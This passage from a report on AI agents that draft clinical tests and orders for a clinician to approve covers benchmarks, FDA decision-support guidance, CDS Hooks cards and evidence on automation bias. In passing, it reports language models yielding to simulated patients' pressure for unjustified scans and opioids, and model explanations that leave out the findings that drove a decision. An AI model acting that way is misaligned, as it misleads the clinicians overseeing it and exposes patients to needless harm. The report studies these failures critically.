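The urine test for blood should come first because it is cheap and the result could change the kind of specialist care she needs. A positive test should be repeated, since a urine infection can also cause bleeding. Cystatin C is the most debatable test on the list. It would be more useful if she were very thin or very muscular, or had lost a leg to diabetes, because creatinine would then be a poorer guide to her kidney function.

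All these tests fit into one visit with one blood draw and one urine sample, so the agent should propose them in a single draft. It should give a separate reason for each so that the doctor can remove any she doesn't want. The metformin reduction shouldn't wait for the results.

A contrast scan has no clear purpose at present. A biopsy could show that something other than diabetes is damaging her kidneys, but nothing in her record suggests that yet. Persistent blood in the urine or a rapid fall in eGFR would be a reason for a nephrologist to consider a biopsy.

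### Experiments that charge for each test

Recent studies of how AI systems choose tests mostly use emergencies or diagnostic puzzles, which differ from the slow monitoring that this patient needs. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment that puts prices on tests. Researchers at Microsoft AI turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals only what the participant requests. Each visit costs $300, and the test prices come mainly from a US health system's 2023 price list.

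| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors, one of whom objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to help. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 on its own ordered a brain scan among other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The MAI-DxO panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Both systems are now old, but the comparison still shows that the instructions given to a model can cut its spending by more than two-thirds without reducing its accuracy.

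The comparison with doctors is much weaker because the doctors were generalists facing rare diseases and were not allowed to search the internet. They also worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304.

No patient in the exercise was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, which is the bigger problem for judging unneeded tests. If a participant ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the language model with access to the case generated a result consistent with it. An unneeded test therefore cost money but would seldom have misled anyone. The exercise has no equivalent of the 95 false positives that cause much of the harm in the 1,000-person example.

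Later benchmarks also use prices. *MedAction* (2026) compared a specially trained model with two others on 100 hard cases. Its accuracy was 70% at $1,011 per case, compared with 62% at $1,162 for o3-mini and 46% at $841 for the general model it was built on. The trained model therefore cost less than o3-mini but 20% more than its base model. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses prices to penalise inefficient testing in general practice, with a blood count priced at $30. Price is a poor measure of harm, though, because even a cheap potassium test could give a falsely high result that leads to the invented patient being taken off lisinopril.

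### More tests than the doctors ordered

MIRA, the agent with the prescribing errors described earlier, also orders tests. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares it with two groups of doctors, using more than 500 real emergency cases. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol reports that MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors, but cautions that the comparison group was very small.

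According to The Next Web, MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors, which can inflate an accuracy score. Topol notes that it ordered more blood tests but fewer scans. This could benefit patients overall, because scans carry more direct risk, but the extra blood tests would also produce more false alarms. The study measured whether MIRA found the disease that brought each patient to hospital, so accuracy alone can't show whether the benefit of fewer scans outweighs the harm of more false alarms.

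Google reports that specialists rated plans by its conversational system AMIE as more precise than those of 21 primary care doctors. The patients were actors, and Topol points out that their three visits were only two days apart. Deciding when to repeat a kidney test, by contrast, takes weeks or months of follow-up.

### Tests the systems left out

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Decision2Care, a system that chooses from fixed options instead of writing text, on 546 emergency admissions. It diagnosed 86.5% of cases correctly and requested 49.7% of the blood tests and 65.9% of the imaging studies in the patients' records. A newer version of MIRA running on Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 91.7% of cases correctly and requested 43.9% of the blood tests and 68.2% of the imaging studies.

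A system can request a low percentage of the recorded tests without missing anything, because hospital doctors also order unneeded tests. In appendicitis, Decision2Care requested only 16.6% of the recorded blood tests and was correct 99.9% of the time. Its heart attack results are more worrying, because it obtained a heart tracing or troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in only 52% of its runs, and its accuracy was 69.2%. These results come from 13 admissions, and some records may not have contained either test.

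One of the system's errors shows how omitting a test can make a case look too certain to need review. The patient had pancreatitis, but the system never ordered a pancreatic enzyme test and confidently diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder. When Bao and colleagues added the enzyme result from the record, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the system's confidence fell enough that it would have sent the case to a clinician.

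The experiment also showed that tests can guide treatment even when they add little to diagnosis. Removing the routine blood tests changed diagnostic accuracy by no more than 1.3 percentage points, but without kidney, salt and glucose results, the system became much less likely to order salt replacement or glucose control. An agent that looks after kidney patients mostly orders tests to guide treatment, so benchmarks that score only the diagnosis will undervalue those tests.

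Decision2Care orders a test when it puts the probability that the test is needed at 0.5 or more. A single threshold is hard to defend for tests with such different risks. Let p be the probability that the patient needs the test, M the harm of omitting a needed test and U the harm of ordering an unneeded one. The agent should propose the test if pM is greater than (1 − p)U, which means

p > U / (U + M)

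A 50% threshold is right only if missing a needed test is as harmful as doing an unneeded one. If missing a needed potassium test is nine times as harmful as doing an unneeded one, the agent should propose the test whenever the probability that it is needed is above 10%. If the ratio were reversed, as it might be for a biopsy, the threshold would be 90%.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese hospital, giving seven AI systems only the evidence available at each stage. Here too, omissions were the most common type of failure. Omitted time-critical actions, which include treatments as well as tests, made up 42.0%, followed by settling on a diagnosis too early at 15.0%. Of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The exact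 harm rate depends on who is judging, because ten raters with clinical backgrounds who assessed the same 50 errors agreed only slightly more often than chance on which were potentially harmful.

### Tests ordered because the patient insisted

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite failure. In part of the experiment, 19 language models played doctors treating a 30-year-old with typical migraine symptoms and no warning signs. The models' instructions included the guideline against a CT scan. Another language model played the patient and kept asking for the scan across ten exchanges, for instance by claiming to fear a brain tumour or citing a supposed study.

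The models agreed to the scan in 44.0% of these conversations, compared with 27.2% for an equally unjustified request for opioids, perhaps because the harm of a scan is less obvious. The average will soon be out of date, because the models are from October 2025, but results varied widely between models. Across all the scenarios, including one about antibiotics, two models never agreed to the request and six agreed more than half the time. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Software played all the doctors in these conversations, so the study can't show whether human doctors would have refused more often.

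This matters for an agent that reads patients' messages as well as their results. If the invented patient writes that her sister had kidney cancer and she wants a CT scan, the agent should pass on her request and the family history in her own words. It shouldn't turn the request into a recommendation with a draft order attached, because her doctor might mistake her worry for the agent's finding.

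## What should a recommendation show the clinician?

A draft order for a CT scan looks the same whether an abnormal result or a frightened patient's message prompted it. The doctor can tell which only if the order includes the reasons for it, in a form that is quicker to check than to work out from scratch.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a list of what those reasons should include. It wrote the list for a legal purpose, to separate the decision-support software it regulates as medical devices from the software it doesn't regulate, so the list omits several things an approving doctor needs.

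### FDA's list

Software must meet four criteria to stay outside device regulation. Under Criterion 4, it must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" instead of relying primarily on them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, recommends telling the user:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the intended patients
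- which data the software needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they must be
- in plain language, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- the relevant facts about this patient and "other knowns/unknowns", such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values"

The first three can go in the product's labelling, but the last has to appear in the output for each patient. This division is sensible because a doctor reviewing the twentieth proposal of the afternoon needs to know, for instance, that the patient has no HbA1c on record, but doesn't need to reread how the vendor validated the software. FDA also wants the software to identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version, and suggests showing how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria.

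FDA's worked examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in a transcript, show how much detail a recommendation needs to meet Criterion 4. One product that meets it lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline behind them, explains how the patient fits the guideline's criteria and reports any expected data that were missing. A second product, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor can't see which items from the record it used or which of them mattered most. A third product ranks depression treatments and discloses its inputs but also fails, partly because it doesn't show which studies best match the patient or what the drug labels warn about.

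Criterion 4 concerns what a doctor would be able to check. Software can meet it even if every doctor signs without looking.

### Ten fields

The table expands FDA's list to include what a doctor needs when deciding whether to approve a recommendation. Several additions address omissions that PhysicianBench found, such as the lack of a monitoring plan.

| Field | Error it helps to catch | Does Criterion 4 ask for it? |
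|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, with the full dose and any order it replaces | A note that describes one action while the draft contains another; an old prescription that keeps running | Taken for granted |
| Triggering data, with dates | A result from before an illness or a dose change | Yes, though dates appear only in an example |
| Guideline and version | An outdated rule, or a weak suggestion presented as a strong one | Yes |
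| Contraindications checked | A check that the agent never ran, or ran on the wrong part of the record | Only in examples |
| Missing data | A patient who looks stable because nobody has tested her | Yes |
| Uncertainty | A borderline result treated as a clear one | In part |
| Alternatives, including no change | A reasonable option that the agent never considered | No |
| Urgency | A dangerous dose waiting in a routine queue | No |
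| Follow-up | A new drug with no blood test to check its effects | No |
| Expiry | A signature on a proposal that no longer fits the patient | No |

For contraindications, the card should show where the agent looked. If the agent checked only the allergy list, the card should read "No angioedema in the allergy list" rather than "No angioedema", which suggests that someone asked the patient. The doctor can then see that the agent could have missed a mention in an old clinic letter.

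Uncertainty has at least three sources, and a single confidence percentage combines them. The invented patient's eGFR of 41 might be 46 on a repeat test. The guideline's advice to halve metformin is an ungraded practice point. The agent may also have misread her medication list. A repeat test would help with the eGFR and a phone call with the medication list, but neither would strengthen the evidence for halving the dose.

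Urgency creates a legal problem as well as a clinical one. FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the professional probably won't have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. A proposal to halve metformin over the next two weeks almost certainly doesn't, but a proposal to stop it today might if the patient has been vomiting and her eGFR has dropped to 28.

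### Cards

HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, has a standard called *CDS Hooks* for delivering recommendations inside a patient's record. The record system contacts a decision-support service at set points in the doctor's work, called hooks, such as when the doctor opens a patient's chart. The service returns cards, which can contain information, suggested changes that the doctor may accept or reject, or links to another program.

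A service should reply in about half a second. Few agents can search a record and reason about it that quickly. The language-model agents that Bao and colleagues timed took more than 90 seconds per case. An agent would therefore have to prepare its card before the doctor opens the chart, perhaps days before, so the card can be out of date when the doctor reads it.

The standard handles missing data well because it distinguishes a result that isn't in the record from one that wasn't retrieved. A service can ask the record system to send certain data with each request, such as the latest HbA1c. If the record contains no result, the system sends "null". If the system couldn't or didn't retrieve the result, it leaves the entry out. The patient may need a test in the first case, but in the second the agent needs to look for the result again. An agent that treated both cases as "no HbA1c" would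 sometimes propose a test that the patient had last week. A service that can't obtain the data it requires must return an error.

HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksResponse* requires each card to have a summary of under 140 characters, one of three urgency levels (info, warning or critical) and a source. Longer details are optional. The record system may hide the details of a non-urgent card until the user clicks to see them, according to the documentation for HAPI FHIR, a software library that implements the standard.

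A card can also contain suggestions, each with one or more actions that the record system carries out if the doctor accepts. HL7's *StructureDefinition CRDHooksResponse instructions*, written for a related use of the standard, require any card with suggestions to specify how the doctor may select among them. Cards may list reasons for declining, and each reason must have wording that people can read.

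There are no separate fields for contraindications, missing data, uncertainty, follow-up or expiry. A developer can write them into the details, which is good enough for the doctor but not for other software. Software can't reliably enforce an expiry date written in a paragraph, so the agent should also store that date separately.

### From proposal to order

The orders use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's format for health data. Each prescription, referral or test request has a status, which shows how far it has progressed (for example, from "draft" to "active"), and an intent, which shows how much authority it carries. A "proposal" is a suggestion that authorises nothing, a "plan" records an intention, and an "order" authorises someone to act.

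For the metformin reduction, the steps would be:

1. The agent creates a proposal.
2. The agent, or the record system, creates a draft order that refers back to the proposal.
3. The doctor signs, and the order's status changes from draft to active.
4. The record system sends the order to the pharmacy.

In FHIR, a request's status can change, but its intent should stay the same. Software should therefore create a new order and leave the proposal unchanged. If the doctor changes the dose, the hospital can later compare the agent's proposal with the signed order.

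Hospitals can also base permissions on these labels, so that the agent's account can create proposals and draft orders but can't make an order active.

### A card for the invented patient

This card covers the metformin reduction, the most urgent of the patient's medication changes. The agent prepared the card on 6 October 2026. The dates are invented.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Halve metformin to 500 mg twice daily: eGFR was 41 on 5 Oct 2026, so 2,000 mg a day is too much. No HbA1c on record. |
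| Urgency | Warning |
| Source | KDIGO diabetes guideline, 2022: practice point on metformin dose (ungraded) |
| Details: data | eGFR 41 on 5 October 2026 and 52 on 4 August 2025. Metformin 1,000 mg twice daily, last renewed on 14 September 2026. |
| Details: how the guideline applies | At an eGFR of 30 to 44, the advised dose is about half the usual maximum, or 1,000 mg a day. |
| Details: contraindications checked | eGFR is not below 30. The allergy list does not include metformin. No contrast scan is booked. Notes and messages since 5 October do not mention vomiting or acute illness. |
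| Details: missing | HbA1c; a repeat eGFR; confirmation of the dose she actually takes |
| Details: uncertainty | Normal variation could put a repeat eGFR above 45, where this reduction would not be routine. |
| Details: alternatives | Wait for a repeat eGFR, which means about two more weeks at twice the advised dose. Stop metformin, which the US label requires only below an eGFR of 30. |
| Details: follow-up | HbA1c now and three months after the change; creatinine and potassium within two weeks |
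| Details: expiry | 20 October 2026, or earlier if there is a medication change, a hospital admission or a report of vomiting. The software checks any newer eGFR before the order goes out. |
| Suggestion 1 | End the order for 1,000 mg twice daily and start one for 500 mg twice daily. |
| Suggestion 2 | Make no change now, and repeat the creatinine test within two weeks. |
| Selection | At most one suggestion |
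| Reasons for declining | She already takes less than the record shows; waiting for a repeat test; another clinician manages her diabetes; she declines; other |

The summary should include the missing HbA1c, and at 116 characters it has just enough room. The doctor may never open the details, and a patient with high blood glucose will probably need another diabetes drug once the metformin dose falls.

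Suggestion 1 combines two actions so that the patient doesn't end up taking both prescriptions. One signature should end the old order and start the new one. If accepting the card ended the old order at once but left the new one as a draft, she could run out of metformin while the draft waited for a signature. This could easily happen, because clinicians in the Boston blood pressure trial left most of the orders they placed unsigned.

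### Approve, modify, reject or defer

| Decision | The order | The agent's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Becomes active if the data still support it | Check that she collects the tablets, and arrange the blood tests |
| Modify | The doctor edits the draft, then signs it | Check the edited order before it goes out, and keep both versions |
| Reject | The draft is cancelled | Act on the reason, and don't repeat the proposal unless something relevant changes |
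| Defer | Stays a draft, with a date to return to it | Bring it back on that date, or sooner if a new result arrives |

A modified order needs new checks because the old ones applied to a different dose. If the doctor changes 500 mg to 850 mg twice daily, the patient will take 1,700 mg a day, well above the advised 1,000 mg. The agent should point this out and let the doctor proceed, since the doctor may know something that isn't in the record.

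What happens after a rejection should depend on the reason for it. If the patient already takes one tablet a day instead of two, the medication list is wrong, and someone should correct it before the agent uses it again. If the doctor is waiting for a repeat test, the agent should return to the proposal when the result arrives. Proposing the same dose reduction every week regardless of the reason would make the agent no better than a badly designed alert.

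CDS Hooks covers these four decisions only roughly. The record system can report a card as accepted or overridden, with a reason, but the standard has no separate outcome for a deferral. If the doctor ignores the card, the service receives no report, so it can't distinguish a doctor who wants more time from one who never saw the proposal. An agent that follows patients for months has to keep its own record of deferrals.

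### The recheck before execution

Suppose a blood test on 18 October puts the patient's eGFR at 28, and the doctor signs the metformin order on 19 October, a day before it expires. The order was correct when the agent drafted it, but it would now leave her on 1,000 mg a day of a drug she should stop.

To catch this, ordinary code can rerun the dosing rule on the current record just before the order goes out, and release the order only if the rule gives the same proposal. A new eGFR of 43 would still support halving the dose, so the order would go out without troubling the doctor. An eGFR of 46 would not, so the order would go back to the doctor. An eGFR of 28 would also send it back, marked as urgent. The software shouldn't replace the order with a better one on its own, because the doctor approved only this dose.

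Comparing proposals causes fewer interruptions than cancelling a draft whenever new data arrive, because some new data, such as a cholesterol result, don't affect a metformin proposal. But the comparison catches only changes in data that the rule uses. If the patient sends a message about vomiting and her eGFR is unchanged, the rule will produce the same proposal. The hospital also needs a short list of events that always send a draft back, such as a hospital admission or a report of vomiting.

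CDS Hooks suits this purpose because a service can respond at more than one point in the doctor's work, including when the doctor signs an order. Some orders need another recheck later. For example, if an insurer takes a month to approve an SGLT2 inhibitor, the prescription will reach the pharmacy a month after the doctor signed it. If the laboratory system is down, the software should treat the recheck as failed and hold the order, but the doctor needs a way to release orders for treatments that can't wait.

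### What the log records

Thongprayoon and colleagues want decision logs to record the inputs, reasoning and constraints behind each recommendation, and to link every action to the state of the system at the time. When something goes wrong, they want hospitals to examine the agent's reasoning, how clinicians interacted with the agent, and whether it escalated at the right time.

For the metformin order, a useful log would include:

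- the values the agent read, as they stood at the time, and the data it failed to retrieve
- the versions of the agent, the dosing rule and the guideline
- the card as the doctor saw it, and whether the doctor opened the details
- the decision, with its time and reason, and both versions of any edited order
- the result of the recheck, the time of execution and the later blood tests

The log needs to keep the original values because laboratories sometimes correct results. If the eGFR of 41 later turns out to belong to another patient, a log that refers only to the current record will show a dose reduction with no apparent reason. Recording whether doctors opened the details would show how carefully they review. But if a hospital used those records to discipline individual doctors, the doctors would soon open every card without reading any more than before.

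The reasoning is the hardest part to log. A language model can write an explanation of its decision, but Bao and colleagues warn that the explanation may omit the findings that led to the decision. Even a complete log can therefore mislead readers about why the model made its decision.

### An agent that chooses from a menu

Bao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by building Decision2Care, an emergency-care agent that writes no explanations. A decision model reads the patient's record and answers questions that have fixed options. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to order a particular test now, and others require a choice from a list of diagnoses or drug regimens. The model gives each option a probability, and a separate program uses fixed rules to turn the probabilities into actions. An average case involved 233 questions.

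The log contains every question, the patient data used to answer it, the probabilities and the resulting rule. A reviewer can also rerun the decision without a given result. One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after her gallbladder was removed. From the history alone, the model put the probability of a blood clot in the lungs at 0.05 and of gallbladder inflammation at 0.89, even though she no longer had a gallbladder. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan, and a clot was the correct diagnosis. A conventional explanation written at the end might have mentioned only the chest scan.

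The same design is used to select drugs. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the model first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. A check for related allergies flagged ceftriaxone, so the model next chose cefazolin, which the check also flagged. The third combination, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed the allergy check and a check against the patient's kidney function. The doctor would be able to see the two rejected drugs as well as the final combination.

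In the test on 546 past admissions, Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case and cost about a quarter of a cent. When Bao and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.70, it kept 269 cases and would have passed the other 277 to a clinician. It diagnosed 265 of the cases it kept correctly (98.5%), and 67 of its 71 errors were among the cases it would have passed on. In each of the four cases it kept and got wrong, a single imaging report had made it too confident. Without that report, it would have reached the right diagnosis in three of them.

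Decision2Care's confidence also fell when the evidence was misleading. After Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive results with normal ones, it kept only 4.2% of cases. It was right in 84.3% of those, so about one confident diagnosis in six was still wrong.

The treatment results are harder to interpret. In an evaluation against guidelines, 88.2% of the system's drug decisions were rated adherent, compared with 81.4% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. But the evaluation covered only cases that the systems being compared had already diagnosed correctly. The system's drug orders also matched the hospital's poorly, scoring 40 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. Some of the hospital's departures from guidelines were probably mistakes, but others may have reflected facts about the patient that the evaluation left out.

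No clinician approved or rejected an order in this experiment, so it can't show whether the detailed log helps anyone catch errors. Bao and colleagues tested only whether higher confidence went with fewer errors, not whether a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.80 is right 80% of the time. They call for prospective studies.

A menu suits metformin, where the main choices are to keep, halve or stop the drug. It also prevents the agent from proposing a test or drug that doesn't exist. But the agent can't choose anything its developers left out. If "ask about over-the-counter painkillers" isn't on the menu, the model will divide its probabilities among the other options and may give one of them a high probability without accounting for the patient's ibuprofen. Bao and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose options for the decision model to score. This might fill such gaps, but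 it would also allow invented options again.

### Pre-selection, length, order and confidence

Hospitals have little direct evidence to guide these design choices. The Boston trial pre-selected its orders, and a few clinicians appear to have signed them by mistake, but it had no comparison group that saw the same orders unselected. A reasonable compromise is to pre-select a routine blood test, where an accidental order does little harm, and leave the options for a drug change unselected, which adds one click for the doctor. The agent's developer may not get to decide, because CDS Hooks lets a service mark a suggestion as recommended but leaves the record system to choose whether to pre-select it.

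The metformin card contains roughly 300 words. At an ordinary reading speed, a doctor would need about six minutes to read five such cards, which is too long for most clinic visits. The FDA recommends "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information" and making further detail available as appropriate. But people don't always click to see more. In the Beijing trial described earlier, suggestions for new drugs that doctors had to click to see made no significant difference to prescribing, while automatic warnings about unsafe drugs may have made a difference. The click may not be the reason, because starting a drug is a different decision from avoiding one. Still, the summary should include any fact that could reverse the decision.

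The order of the information could also matter, because a doctor who reads "halve metformin" first may look at the eGFR only to confirm it. Showing the data first, or asking for the doctor's own decision before revealing the agent's, should encourage independent thought but takes longer. When Bao and colleagues asked three intensive care doctors to predict whether patients would survive, the doctors took a median of 3.4 minutes to make their own prediction. Reviewing the agent's prediction afterwards took another 1.2 minutes, and would presumably have taken longer if they hadn't just studied the case. The extra time may be worthwhile before stopping a transplant patient's immunosuppressant, but it is hard to justify for a routine potassium test.

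Displayed confidence is the most doubtful of the four. In the Decision2Care results, about a quarter of the diagnoses below the threshold were wrong, compared with 1 in 67 above it, so confidence is a good way to decide which cases deserve the most attention. Showing the number to the reviewing doctor is riskier. The four confident errors would have appeared with scores of 0.70 or more, encouraging the doctor to relax in exactly the cases where the agent most needed correcting. (The tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions is called automation bias.)

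Showing the doctor what would change the recommendation may be more useful. For the invented patient, that could be "a repeat eGFR above 45 would remove the reason for this reduction", which the doctor can check with a blood test. FDA notes that developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets Criterion 4. For an agent, the test should include some deliberately wrong proposals, such as a metformin card based on another patient's eGFR, and compare how many of these errors doctors catch with each version of the card.

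## Does clinician review catch bad recommendations?

A clear card helps only if the clinician rejects wrong proposals and accepts right ones. The evidence so far suggests that clinicians do neither reliably. In Kenyan clinics that used a language model for advice, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the patient's final record, and clinicians ignored most of the advice that would have made care safer.

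### A simple model of review

Suppose an agent makes N proposals, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. Then

errors reaching patients = N × e × (1 − c)

With 1,000 proposals, 5% of them wrong and 60% of those caught, reviewers stop 30 errors and let 20 through.

The formula leaves out the effect of review on the 950 good proposals. If clinicians wrongly reject 10% of them, patients lose 95 useful actions, or about three for every error stopped. On these figures, review is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong action is at least 3.2 times the benefit of a useful one. Review also delays the other 855 good proposals, and a clinician's edit can turn a correct proposal into a wrong one.

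The agent's error rate and the share of its errors that clinicians catch (c) probably affect each other. If 5% of proposals are wrong, a clinician who approves everything is right 95% of the time, and so has little reason from daily experience to check more carefully. If the vendor improves the agent until only 1% are wrong, c may well fall.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on real British patient records. The model identified every patient who had a medication problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who had none. But it got all the issues and interventions right in only 46.9% of patients. An agent like this would be good at flagging charts for a clinician to review but poor at preparing orders for signature.

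### Wrong advice that clinicians follow

Automation bias can take two forms: following wrong advice, and missing something because the system didn't mention it. Most experiments measure the first.

The clearest study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, is by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists also saw a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

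An agent that has been right for weeks would build trust in much the same way. But the exact figures won't apply to a working system, because the researchers invented the suggestions and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a hospital should accept.

Clinicians did better with electrocardiograms (ECGs, or heart tracings). *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. One in ten patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Clinicians may do better when the advice is easier to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. If so, review should be fairly reliable for the invented patient's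 metformin reduction, because the doctor needs only one eGFR and one dose, and less reliable for a claim that diabetes explains her kidney decline, which is much harder to check.

Neither experiment used a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

The best real-world figures come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe. In the first version of AI Consult, a tool Penda built into its health record, clinicians pressed a button to get advice from GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of doctors review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The panel judged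 that 99% of the advice matched local guidelines, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted 25 of the 115 fully and 42 partly, so 67 (58%) reached the final record. That is about 46 per 1,000 consultations, more than twice the 20 in the example above. Follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result.

These judgements are less reliable than they appear from the percentages. One evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 cases that the panel considered major. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the major cases, they found that many were matters of opinion and that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing, rather than correcting, a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

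The table shows what each result would mean for 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and a radiologist could misread a mammogram without copying the suggestion.

| Reviewers | Wrong advice | Share left uncorrected | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Supposed AI categories for mammograms | 80% | 40 |
| Kenyan clinicians, mostly clinical officers | Harmful recommendations from AI Consult | 58% | 29 |
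| Very experienced radiologists | Supposed AI categories for mammograms | 55% | 27 |
| Clinicians reading ECGs | Computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation | 25% | 13 |

The table leaves out actions that the agent should have proposed but didn't, such as a statin for the invented patient. These omissions may matter more than wrong proposals. Chen and colleagues note that omissions caused most of the severe potential harm in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark that rates AI advice on electronic consultations.

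### Good advice that clinicians reject

Alert fatigue develops when people see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them. Clinicians then dismiss proposals without reading them, just as automation bias leads them to approve proposals unread. The same clinician can easily do both, approving proposals that look familiar and dismissing the rest.

In the Kenyan records, clinicians ignored good advice far more often than they adopted bad advice. In 362 consultations, they continued with a potentially harmful plan after the model had given helpful guidance. They acted on a smaller share of the beneficial advice (22%) than of the harmful advice (58%), partly because a clinician has to change something to benefit from good advice but can be counted as adopting a harmful recommendation by leaving an existing mistake alone.

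Override rates are similarly hard to interpret because they count rejections of good and bad proposals alike. Clinicians overrode more than half of the Boston blood pressure alerts, sometimes for clearly good reasons. A useful study also needs experts to judge whether each override was right.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the second version of AI Consult, which runs in the background and shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. As part of the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 195 of these alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, an override rate of 80.5% if partial refusals are included.

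The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 284 were overrides, the other 521 of the 805 overrides (65%) were unjustified. Clinicians may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down for a few of these, but probably not for most.

Better use of the advice might not have changed much for patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 people, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Experts rated the treatment plans in the AI Consult group as better, though.

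An earlier study of the same version, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians with and without the tool across almost 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and employs several of its authors. The raters also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error.

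The most useful result for an approval system is how Penda got clinicians to respond to alerts. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both in the group that saw the alerts and in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how their own rate compared with their colleagues'. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards.

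Penda also had to avoid alert fatigue. An early version gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians couldn't realistically fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next. The timing of advice also mattered, because clinicians were reluctant to take back a plan they had already explained to the patient.

AI Consult checks the clinician's plan, whereas in an approval system the clinician checks the agent's. In both, the easiest course is to do nothing. A clinician who does nothing in response to AI Consult leaves their own mistakes in place, while one who does nothing with a draft order blocks it whether it is right or wrong.

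### Doctors who approved AMIE's advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google study of something closer to clinician approval. A version of AMIE interviewed patients by text but was not supposed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reviewed both alongside the full transcript. The doctor could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

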